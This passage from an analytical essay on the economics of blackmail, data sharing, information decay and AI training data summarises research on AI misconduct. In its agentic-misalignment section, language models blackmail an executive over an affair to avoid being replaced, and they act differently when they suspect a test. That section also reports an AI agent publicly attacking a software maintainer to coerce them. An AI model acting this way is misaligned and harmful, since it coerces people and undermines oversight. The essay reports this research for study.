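Organisations can limit the damage by dividing authority. If a contract were too large for the official to approve alone, the service would also have to coerce or deceive a second signatory. If each signatory had an independent 30% chance of giving in, both would give in only 9% of the time. The service would also run a greater risk of being reported, because it would have to approach two people.

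*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on a website about the risks of extreme future suffering, points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade. Both sides would prefer some payment to a refusal followed by punishment. So the figure of 30 is only an upper limit, and the official may be able to bargain for less, especially if the service badly needs the contract signed.

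### When a threat fails

The official can also disclose the secret first. Suppose the ministry treats people who come forward leniently, so confessing would do the official 60 units of harm. The official would then weigh the harm of complying against 60 instead of 80, and the most the service could extract would fall from 30 to 10. If confessing did less than 50 units of harm, no demand would work. An employer can therefore protect itself from blackmail by making confession less harmful to its staff, even if it can't prevent leaks.

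Reporting the threat can help even if the official doesn't reveal the whole secret. The ministry can remove the official's power to sign contracts, which leaves the service with nothing to gain. Investigators may also identify the people who made the threat.

If the official or the ministry can retaliate, carrying out the threat becomes riskier for the service, and q0 falls. In the example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would leave the service unable to extract anything. A government could expel the service's officers or expose its other operations, but a private citizen usually has no comparable way to retaliate.

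A threat can also fail because the information is wrong. Schneier warns that errors spread as organisations combine databases. He mentions DOGE's claim that people over 150 years old were receiving Social Security benefits, which came from the way old software handled dates. A blackmailer who relied on a mismatched medical record might threaten someone with another person's secret.

### A language model with access to a company's email

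Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes an experiment in which language models found compromising information in a set of emails and used it for blackmail. A model called Alex monitored all staff email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and could send messages without human approval. The researchers told the model that its main goal was to serve American interests.

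Two short email threads mattered most. In one, the model learned that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. In the other, a woman told Johnson that he had left his tie under her bed, and he angrily told her never to write to his work address about such things. The model could infer that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair. The emails were in the model's context, not its training data.

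The researchers first watched Claude Sonnet 3.6 find the emails by operating a simulated desktop. They then gave the emails as text to 16 models from several developers, running each model 100 times. In another version, the replacement system had the same goals and they gave the model no goal of its own, so the only pressure was the threat of replacement.

| Model | Blackmail rate with conflicting goals and a threat of replacement (%) | Blackmail rate with a threat of replacement only (%) |
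|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
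| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The experiment shows that these models could find leverage in mostly routine email, a job that once needed a human analyst. It doesn't show that the blackmail would have worked, because there was no real Johnson to respond. One message from Claude Opus 4 combined a threat with an assurance: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Under the compliance condition, Johnson would have had good reason to doubt the assurance, since the model would still have had the emails the next day. He might also have been able to shut the model down early. In some runs the models gave up their leverage by revealing the affair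 at once. Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Johnson's wife, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to the whole company to discredit him.

### Objections and later results

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to behave harmfully. They had also closed off other options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. The important emails were close together, which may have led the models to assume they were meant to use them.

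Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a further 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The artificial setting could therefore have lowered the rates, although a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted.

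The rates also depended heavily on wording. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that assigning GPT-4.1 the role of a "principal" reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 11% in a version of the affair scenario. The figures in the table are best read as evidence of what the models could do under pressure, not of how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

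Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in this test, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had done so at all. Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mainly from pre-training, and that later safety training failed to suppress it because that training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without tasks in which the model used tools such as email.

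Across three tests, including the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% after training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios. Adding explanations of the ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. The researchers got the same improvement by training on advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas, using just three million tokens, about three times the size of the official's archive.

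A small replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) suggests that the change wasn't limited to Claude. Four newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI took no harmful action in 48 runs, split evenly between the blackmail scenario and one about leaking company secrets. Some of the blackmail runs ended before the model had finished its answer. The researchers suspect that developers now train their models to refuse these scenarios because they have been public for so long. If so, the test is now weak evidence of how models would behave in unfamiliar situations.

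Newer tests support that suspicion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the original scenarios contrived, and wrote 35 more realistic ones, set in seven industries, for *AM-Bench*. They ran ten models 25 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs, Grok 4.20 in 36.3%, GPT-5.5 in 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. The scenarios cover many kinds of misconduct, including deception and sabotage, so these rates can't be compared directly with the blackmail rates from 2025. The results do show that some recent models still take harmful opportunities they come across in their work.

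In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no comparable behaviour outside tests. By the following summer there was at least one real case of attempted coercion, which *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes briefly. An AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer maintainer of public software who had rejected its code, to pressure the volunteer into changing their mind.

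## What happens to the value when others hold the same data

Anyone can copy a secret without taking it from its holder, just as with training data, so people are mistaken when they call training data non-rival and secrets rival. If a second intelligence service copied the official's emails, the first service would still have every word, but it could gain less from them. A second AI company that trained on the emails would not make the first company's model any worse.

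### Why firms hoard data that others could use

Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which firms make products from labour and data. A firm's output is

Y = D^η · L

where L is the number of workers, D is the amount of data, and η (eta) is a small number that measures how much data matters. If the firm doubles its workforce and keeps the same data, its output doubles, because all the workers can use the same data at once. If data were like desks, the firm would need twice as much of it just to keep each worker equally productive. Doubling the data as well multiplies output by a further 2^η. With Jones and Tonetti's η of 0.06, twice the labour and twice the data produce about 2.085 times the output. Economists call this *increasing returns*.

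The value of η is based on what Jones and Tonetti call "a casual guess" that data accounts for no more than about 5% of the economy. They also looked at image-recognition systems, where doubling the number of training images reduced errors by 5–6% on average. That supports the shape of the formula, but they had no way to convert error rates into productivity.

In the model, every sale also generates data. Each mile driven in a Tesla, for example, can help make later trips safer. If carmakers share their data, each can learn from every firm's customers instead of only its own. The economy therefore gains a lot from sharing, and the only limit on the best amount is people's dislike of losing privacy.

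A firm that shares its data makes it easier for competitors to displace it. Jones and Tonetti assume that this risk rises with the square of the share of data that others can use, up to a rate of 20% a year for a firm that shares everything. When a competitor takes over a product, the original firm's shareholders lose, but society doesn't, because customers can still buy the product. In the baseline example in their 2020 slides, firms share 16% of their data with others, compared with 66% in the social optimum. This keeps the displacement rate at about 0.5% a year, compared with 8.7% at the optimum.

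The table also gives the 2019 paper's results. Welfare is the fraction of consumption at the optimum that would leave people equally well off, after allowing for privacy.

| Who controls the data | Share others use (2019 paper) | Share others use (2020 slides) | Welfare (2019 paper) | Welfare (2020 slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner (the optimum) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Consumers | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
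| Firms | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.925 | 0.892 |
| Firms, with sharing banned | 0 | 0 | 0.396 | 0.343 |

The slides list the same parameters as the paper, but those parameters give an optimum of 0.56. An optimum of 0.66 would require an η of about 0.08, so the slides' results probably come from different parameters. In both versions, firms share slightly less than a quarter of the ideal amount.

Jones and Tonetti offer these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate for a real economy. They also assume that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. The CGO, an American policy research centre, objects that data is often specific to the firm that collected it. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but an official report said it would probably be hard to sell because another company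 would struggle to absorb it. The CGO overstates its objection when it claims that the model fails if firms can't learn from each other's data, because the model covers that case when sharing is banned. But if data is mostly specific to one firm, both firms and society lose less when firms hoard it. General text for training language models probably fits Jones and Tonetti's assumption better than casino records do.

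### Profit without extra output

Some information makes its holder richer without increasing output. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer called one kind *foreknowledge*, which means learning early what everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather. He contrasted it with *discovery*, which means uncovering something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a new alloy.

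In his example, everyone in a community has 100 units of corn now. Next year, each person will have 200 units if conditions are good, which they consider 60% likely, and 80 if conditions are bad. They can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A good-year claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a bad-year claim costs 0.5, because corn would be scarcer in a bad year.

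Suppose one person learns that next year will be good. Nobody else knows that claims to bad-year corn are worthless, so that person can sell claims to 80 units of it for 40 units of today's corn. Those 40 units buy claims to another 133 units of good-year corn, giving the person 333 units next year instead of 200. The community has no more corn than before, so everyone else together has 133 fewer units.

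If the whole community had learned the forecast before trading, nobody would have bought a bad-year claim. Each person would have ended up with the same 200 units as without the forecast, so the community should pay nothing for it.

This conclusion depends on people being unable to change what they produce. Hirshleifer also considers a version in which each person can invest one unit of corn to produce either 25 more units in a good year or 24 more in a bad one. A public forecast is then useful, because everyone can invest for the right conditions. A private forecast still isn't useful, because the one person who knows that a good year is coming does better to invest for a bad year. Claims to 24 units of bad-year corn sell for 12 units today, while claims to 25 units of good-year corn sell for only 7.5.

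The supplier that learned the ministry's spending limit also profited this way, gaining $1 million on average, all of it from the ministry, while supplying the same software. A blackmailer's gain from the official's secret is a transfer too, although the secret is not foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense because it might never come out. Unlike a blackmailer, a speculator eventually wants the news to spread. The person with the corn forecast could put everything into good-year claims at 0.3, publish the forecast, and sell some of the claims when the price reached 0.5.

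Discoveries can also bring this kind of profit. Hirshleifer points out that Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, could have speculated on the price of cotton or of cotton-growing land. Similarly, an AI company that knew its next model would be much better could bet against the shares of firms the model would harm. This profit would be a transfer from other investors, on top of whatever the model added to output, and would depend on those investors not knowing how good the model would be.

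### Selling one tip to many traders

In 1986, the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer studied a single seller offering information about an asset to many traders. Bergemann and Ottaviani explain in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets* (2021) that traders who act on the information move the asset's price, and other traders can then infer some of the information from the price without paying for it. The more widely the seller distributes the information, the more the price reveals and the less each copy is worth.

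Profits can shrink quickly as more traders hold the same information, even if nobody learns from the price. Suppose a share trades at $100, informed traders know it is worth $110, and each share they buy raises the price they all pay by one cent. A single informed trader does best to buy 500 shares, which raises the price to $105 and gives a profit of $2,500. If there are two informed traders and each chooses the best quantity given what the other buys, each buys 333 shares and makes $1,111. With ten, the profit falls to about $83 each, or $826 in total. A seller of the information could therefore charge one trader about three times as much as ten traders together would pay.

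In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, the seller can protect the value of the information by limiting the number of buyers or by adding random errors. Depending on the conditions, the seller may do best with either method, both, or neither. A seller who adds errors may do best to give each trader a different error, so that the errors largely cancel out and don't affect the price.

More holders can also make information more valuable. *Information Sale and Competition*, by Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, models the sale of demand forecasts to competing firms. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a forecast of strong demand leads every informed firm to produce more, which lowers the price and makes the forecast worth less to each of them. If the firms compete by setting prices, the same forecast leads them all to charge more. Each firm gains more from raising its price when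 its competitors do the same, so the seller does best to sell every firm its most accurate forecast.

Wider access can hurt the people the data describes even as it reduces each holder's profit. *Open data and financial market quality*, a theoretical paper from 2026, considers data about other people's trading intentions, which doesn't help anyone work out what an asset is worth and is useful only for trading against those people. The paper argues that a data monopoly can protect traders by limiting how widely this data circulates, and that antitrust rules that force the monopoly to share it would help opponents target them.

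### A second blackmailer

In the earlier blackmail example, disclosure would do the official 100 units of harm, and complying reduced the probability of disclosure from 0.8 to 0.5. The service could therefore extract at most 30 units.

Now suppose a rival service has the same emails and might publish them to stop the contract if the official signs it. The official puts the chance of this at 40%, independently of what the first service does. The probability of disclosure after complying is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7, while the probability after refusing is still 0.8. The most the first service can extract falls from 30 to

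(0.8 − 0.7) × 100 = 10

The first service loses two-thirds of its leverage even though the rival has demanded nothing.

The loss is smaller if the second holder is equally likely to publish whether the official refuses or complies. With the same 40% chance, the probability of disclosure rises to 0.88 if the official refuses and 0.7 if the official complies, so the limit is 18. Each additional holder of this kind reduces the limit by another 40%, so a third brings it to 10.8 and a fourth to about 6.5.

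Both services might also make demands. Suppose each, independently, would disclose the secret with probability 0.8 if refused and 0.5 if satisfied. The official's expected loss from disclosure is 96 after refusing both, 90 after satisfying only one, and 75 after satisfying both. The official would therefore give up at most 21 in total to satisfy both, compared with 30 for a single blackmailer. If the services didn't coordinate and each demanded 15, the official would do better to refuse both, and the secret would probably come out.

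These limits depend on what the official believes, so a service has good reason to hide that anyone else has the emails. A ministry that discovered a theft could weaken every blackmailer's position by telling its staff that several parties probably had copies.

Copies affect other uses of the emails differently. If two competing suppliers both know that the ministry will pay $11 million, neither can safely ask for that much, because the other might undercut it. Two intruders with the same stolen password can both copy the files, and each loses access only if the other's activity leads the ministry to change the password. If two services both know that the official wants to be an ambassador, they may have to outbid each other.

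### Keeping and copying a lead in AI

A body of text improves a model by the same amount however many companies hold it, but the lead it gives any one company shrinks as others obtain it. In the earlier scaling-law example, doubling a collection of 15 trillion tokens lowered a model's loss by about 0.015 nats. If a competitor with the same original collection also obtained the additional text, its model would improve by the same amount and the gap would close. A company that wants a lead therefore has the same reason to hoard training data as the firms in Jones and Tonetti's economic model.

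Keeping the data secret doesn't fully protect the lead, because competitors can learn from the model's answers. *Distillation* means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says competitors can use distillation to acquire capabilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently.

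In a later joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies report that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and conclude that it has significantly shortened development times and reduced training costs.

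Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token collection, and adding that much average text would barely change a model's loss. If distillation helps as much as the agencies believe, the outputs must be worth far more per token than ordinary text. That is plausible because the copying company can choose questions its own model answers badly and get a worked answer to each. It also fits the finding that small, well-chosen collections can have large effects in post-training.

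It is harder to establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and those companies also do their own research. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argued that the companies had obtained something more valuable than raw data, since American developers had trained their models on vast datasets that the Chinese companies lacked. He cited an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that distillation lowers the computing power needed to get close to the best models. If so, distillation weakens both American export controls on chips and the advantage of holding exclusive data.

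A company can prevent this kind of copying by keeping a model for internal use, but then it earns nothing from selling access. If it sells access, its lead depends partly on how quickly it improves its models compared with how quickly others can copy them. Distillation threatens the value of leverage data much less. A competitor that distilled a model trained on the official's archive might get a model that writes better government letters, but would be unlikely to learn about the audit.

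### Files that are worth more together

Two parties can each hold part of what they need for blackmail. Suppose one service has heard that the official took a bribe but has no proof, so disclosing the rumour would do only 20 units of harm. A second service has a bank record of the payment but doesn't know whose account it is. With the original probabilities of disclosure, the first service could extract at most 6 and the second nothing. If combining their files raised the harm from disclosure to 100, they could extract up to 30 by acting as one blackmailer. Even if each kept a full copy and made its own demand, they could still extract up to 21 between them.

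Data used for prediction can also be worth more in combination. Bergemann and Ottaviani describe a study of Yahoo searches by Schaefer and Sapi in which data about an individual user and data about many users each made the other more useful. However, the study of Amazon's sales forecasts found no such benefit from combining different dimensions of its data.

Parties with complementary files may struggle to make a deal. As Bergemann and Ottaviani explain, a buyer often can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and may not need to pay after seeing it. The service with the rumour would want to check that the bank record was genuine, but a copy good enough to check might be all it needed to blackmail the official on its own.

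## How fast each kind of data loses its value

Complementary files may lose value while people bargain over them. Some data loses value gradually as the world changes. A ministry's old letters, for example, slowly become less useful for training a model to draft new ones. Other data keeps its full value until an event makes it worthless, as happens to a stolen password when someone changes it.

### Gradual decay and sudden loss

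The simplest formula for gradual loss assumes that data loses the same fraction of its remaining value every year:

V(t) = V0·e^(−λt)

V0 is the starting value, t is the time in years, and λ (lambda) is the decay rate. The half-life is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. At a decay rate of 0.1 a year, data loses roughly a tenth of its remaining value each year and half its value in about seven years.

The same formula works for sudden loss if the event that causes it is equally likely to happen at any time. λ is then the average number of such events a year, and e^(−λt) is the probability that none has happened by time t.

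Several events could end the intelligence service's hold on the official. Suppose ministries discover such thefts at a rate of 0.3 a year, officials resign at a rate of 0.2, and secrets of this kind come out in some other way at a rate of 0.1. If the events are independent, the probability that the hold survives all of them is

e^(−0.3t) × e^(−0.2t) × e^(−0.1t) = e^(−0.6t)

The rates of the different dangers add together, so the hold has a half-life of about 14 months and a 55% chance of lasting a year. Protecting it against only one danger doesn't help much. Even if the secret could never come out in another way, the half-life would rise only to 17 months.

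A file on one official gives the service either full leverage or none. If the service had files on a thousand such officials, the number still useful would fall smoothly, to about 550 after a year.

Neither use of the formula suits an event with a fixed date, such as the audit. The official's dread will probably grow until the audit starts, rather than fade at a steady rate.

### How Reddit posts aged as training data

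In *Time and the Value of Data* (2020), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues measured gradual loss of value using Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. They divided the text into periods, most of them a month long. For each period, they trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on amounts of text ranging from 1.25 million to 40 million words. They then tested the models on text from all the other periods.

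The researchers measured the value of old text by working out how much text from the test period would have produced the same loss. If 50 million old words trained a model as well as 40 million current ones, the old text had kept 80% of its value. By this measure, 100 MB of text was worth 50 MB of current text after about seven years, which gives a λ of about 0.1 a year.

When training text loses half its value, the effect on a model is like halving the amount of text. In the scaling law described earlier, that raises the loss due to limited data by only 21–29%, depending on which constants are used.

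The experiment used only one website, Reddit, and a model with only 45 million parameters. Reddit also attracted more users and a wider range of topics over those years, so some of the decline probably reflects a change in who was writing rather than changes in the same people.

### Why unlimited old data can have limited value

Valavi and colleagues also proved that even an infinite amount of old data can be worth no more than a limited amount of current data. Suppose a model has unlimited old text and learns its probabilities, Pₜ, exactly. If the probabilities in current text are P₀, the model's average loss on current text is

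H(P₀) + KL(P₀‖Pₜ)

H(P₀) is the loss that a perfect predictor of current text would have. The second term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra loss from using the old probabilities. It is greater than zero whenever the old and current probabilities differ, and more old text can't reduce it. A model trained on current text approaches H(P₀) as it gets more data, so at some finite amount it must achieve a lower loss than the model with unlimited old text.

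That amount can be small. Suppose a ministry used to end 80% of its letters with "Yours sincerely" and now ends 90% of them that way. A program that has counted an unlimited number of old letters will predict 80%, and its average loss on current letters will be 0.362 nats, where the lowest possible is 0.325. A program that starts with one imaginary letter of each kind and then counts just ten current letters will do slightly better, with an average loss of 0.359.

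The proof means that no fixed discount rate works for training data in general, because an infinite amount multiplied by any positive discount is still infinite. The discount has to depend on the amount of data as well as its age. Under some further assumptions, Valavi and colleagues show that larger datasets lose a greater share of their value. This makes sense if a model with little data is still learning basic patterns that rarely change, while a model with more data is learning details that change more often. The seven-year half-life therefore applies to 100 MB, or about 25 million tokens, and may not hold for trillions of tokens.

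Old data can also make a model worse if it crowds out newer data. Valavi and colleagues suggest deleting the oldest text whenever the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in quantity. They acknowledge that giving old text less weight would be better in principle, but finding the right weights takes a lot of resources, and a company would have to keep recalculating them.

### Why some topics age faster

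In a second paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2021), Valavi and colleagues compared Reddit forums. They kept the dataset at 100 MB and fitted the exponential formula to each forum's results.

| Reddit forum | Decay rate (per year) | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.004 | 168.9 |
| Relationships | 0.010 | 66.7 |
| Movies | 0.026 | 26.5 |
| Food | 0.048 | 14.4 |
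| Technology | 0.054 | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 0.084 | 8.2 |
| National Football League | 0.100 | 6.9 |
| Politics | 0.151 | 4.6 |
| National Basketball Association | 0.189 | 3.7 |
| World news | 0.233 | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 0.245 | 2.8 |

The longest half-lives are extrapolated from about a decade of data, so the figure for history means that the researchers saw almost no decline. They suggest that the number of new events explains some of the differences. Basketball teams played 82 games a season and American football teams only 16, which gave basketball fans more new things to discuss.

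The smooth formula leaves out some abrupt changes. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value in 2015 and was least useful in February 2016, during the American presidential primaries. Hockey text gained and lost value with the seasons.

Different parts of the official's archive would probably lose value at different rates too. Emails about the minister's current policies might age the way political discussion does, while a tactful refusal could remain a good example for decades.

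### Larger models and much older text

Newer experiments confirm that training text loses value with age. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained separate 411-million-parameter models on each year of web text from three large collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. The models did worse as the gap between training and test years grew. They also did worse on text written after their training year than on text written before it, and developers face this harder case because they can only train on past text.

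Some of the change came from how the text was collected. In 2017, Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and topics shifted more sharply that year than in any other. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a crawl's year is when its pages were collected, not when the facts in them first appeared. A 2024 crawl contains many old pages, so comparing crawls may understate how quickly newly written text changes.

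General ability seems to depend much less on recent text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on web pages collected in May 2013. It scored 48.5 on a set of 22 general tests. A model of the same size, trained on twice as much text drawn from 2013 to 2024, scored 50.6. When the researchers updated models month by month, mixing in more old text improved performance on mathematics and on NumPy, a long-established programming library. But it hurt performance on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, and on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

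In a more extreme test, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on modern web text with the same computing power. The two had similar scores on basic language understanding and numeracy. The model trained on older text knew less, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. That model was also far worse at programming, although it could write a few one-line programs after seeing examples.

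Some of the remaining gap may be due to scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on human-transcribed text. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

If the seven-year half-life applied to general language ability, those 260 billion tokens would now be worth only about 19 million tokens of modern text, far too little to train a model with these skills. The Reddit half-life is therefore a poor guide to how long text stays useful for teaching grammar or arithmetic. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also reports reasonable language understanding from a model trained on only 54 billion tokens, all from historical sources.

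Two other projects suggest ways to limit the effects of age. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that making models larger substantially narrowed the gap between those trained only on text from before a given date and those without that restriction. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on web text in chronological order had about the same general ability as models trained on the same kind of text in random order, but their factual knowledge was more up to date.

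Records of behaviour may lose value faster than general text. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut trained on customer records covering only 25 months. Revolut limited the period partly because older records could reflect products and habits that no longer existed, but also because of the cost of processing more data, so 25 months isn't an estimate of how long the records stay useful.

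### Text from before AI-generated writing

Old text was almost certainly written by a person, which is less and less true of new text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 5 million web pages and corrected for the errors of AI-detection software. It estimates that the share of pages containing text that AI had written or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Since the start of 2025, that share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

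The increase in AI writing online could make older text more valuable to developers who want human writing, but the study measured only how common AI text is, not how it affects training. A direct test would train identical models on equal amounts of older and newer text, then compare them on useful tasks. Thomas and colleagues trained models, but their results don't settle the question because they tested the models on web text. Recent web text contains more AI writing, so models trained on AI writing have an advantage in predicting it.

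Any gain in the value of web text from before 2022 will probably be modest. Developers can already download vast archives of it, so owning a copy gives no one an advantage. They can also still find newer human writing, since AI text appears on only 11.6% of pages on the most widely linked sites, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. AI text also isn't necessarily bad for training, as the success of distillation shows.

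### When better models arrive

A model can lose its commercial or strategic value long before its training data does. Customers will leave if a competitor releases a better model, but the text used to train the old model may still be useful.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If they are right, text nearly a century old has kept much of its value for teaching general skills. A small team could then use it to match a product that led the field in late 2022 and lost that lead within a few years.

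Because the rates add, the faster one has more effect on how long a company's lead lasts. Suppose that competitors' progress alone would halve the lead in a year, a rate of 0.69 per year, and that the ageing of the company's data adds another 0.1. The half-life of the lead falls from 12 months to about 10 and a half, so preventing the data from ageing would extend it by only about six weeks.

The company can still use the data to train its next model, so old training data keeps some value after each model becomes obsolete.

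### How long stolen information stays useful

A stolen password can stay useful for months because many people don't change theirs after a breach, even though it takes only a minute. In *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) studied 63 people with accounts on sites that had announced breaches. Only 13% changed their passwords within three months, and only a third changed them at all during the study.

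Organisations can respond much faster, so intruders have reason to hurry. Schneier's *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* describes how someone with a Russian internet address tried to log in to the National Labor Relations Board using DOGE staff members' correct usernames and passwords. The agency's systems blocked the attempts, which came almost as soon as it had issued the accounts.

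Software flaws that the developer doesn't know about can last much longer. In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 such flaws and estimated that they lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

Those figures predate AI models that can search code for flaws. An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss rate of about 0.145 a year. If AI-assisted searches by developers and other attackers raised that rate by 0.5, the average life would fall to about 19 months. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but any increase shortens the life of a secret flaw. An attacker with the same tools could also find replacements faster, so a stockpile of flaws may lose value while the ability to find new ones becomes more valuable.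 A flaw also stays useful for a while after it is published, because many organisations are slow to install fixes.

Governments also estimate how long their own secrets will matter. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, required American officials to choose a date or event after which a classified document would no longer need protection. If they couldn't identify an earlier one, the usual limit was 10 years, or 25 for more sensitive information. The order allowed agencies to protect the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction for 50 years or more. These periods reflect official caution, so they are better evidence of how secrets differ than of exactly how long each stays useful.

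| Information | Published figure | What usually ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Password from a breached website | 13% of users changed it within three months | The user or organisation changes it |
| Undisclosed software flaw | 6.9 years on average in 2017 | Someone discloses it and users install a fix |
| Ordinary US classified information | Usually up to 10 years | The plan or operation ends |
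| More sensitive US classified information | Up to 25 years | The system or relationship it describes changes |
| Identities of human sources and key weapon designs | 50 years or more | Possibly nothing within a person's lifetime |
| Security-clearance files stolen in 2015 | No expiry date | Details change, and people retire or die |

The last row refers to the theft from the Office of Personnel Management. The agency reported that the intruders took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including some applicants' spouses and partners. They also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The form for a security clearance asks about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and any police record. Congress later required the government to offer victims at least ten years of identity protection, which addressed fraud but could not stop a foreign intelligence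 service from using the files.

Many of the details have gone out of date since 2015 because people have moved house, paid off debts and changed jobs. But their past addresses, siblings and fingerprints stay the same. An intelligence officer who travels under a false name can't replace fingerprints as easily as a password.

Some files may have become more valuable. A junior employee in 2015 might have had nothing that a foreign intelligence service wanted, but could be running a department by 2035. If the employee's file lost 5% of its usefulness every year, it would keep 36% after 20 years. If the employee's decisions had become a hundred times as valuable to the service, the file would be worth 36 times as much as when the service stole it.

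A fact can also remain true while losing its power to harm. An affair may matter less after a divorce, and a prosecutor may no longer be able to bring charges for an old offence. Relationships can last a lifetime. The half-life of nearly 67 years for Reddit's relationship forum measures changes in how people discuss relationships, so it isn't evidence of how long a particular brother or old friend remains a useful contact.

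A genome hardly changes during a person's life. It also contains information about that person's relatives, and scientists may learn to infer more from it. Its value for blackmail could still fall if employers and the public became less concerned about inherited conditions.

Leverage data is therefore perishable when it consists of passwords, plans and bargaining positions, but much less so when it consists of biographies, family ties and genomes. A large file usually contains both kinds, so a single half-life can be misleading. Suppose half of a stolen file's value comes from passwords and plans with a half-life of three months, and half from personal history with a half-life of 20 years. The file would lose nearly half its value in the first year, but would still have 35% left after ten years. Someone who assumed it would keep losing half its value every year would expect only 0.1% to be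 left by then.

### One copy or continuing access

A thief who copies a database once has a *stock* of data, while one who can keep reading it also has a *flow* of new data. Schneier warned that continuing access to government records would give adversaries a "constantly updated source of information" about whom to blackmail or bribe. He urged the government to stop the flow so that the data already taken "will soon be outdated".

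How much continuing access adds depends on how quickly the data decays. Suppose a database is always worth 1 unit a year to someone with up-to-date access, so five years of access are worth 5. A single copy gives a total over T years of

(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

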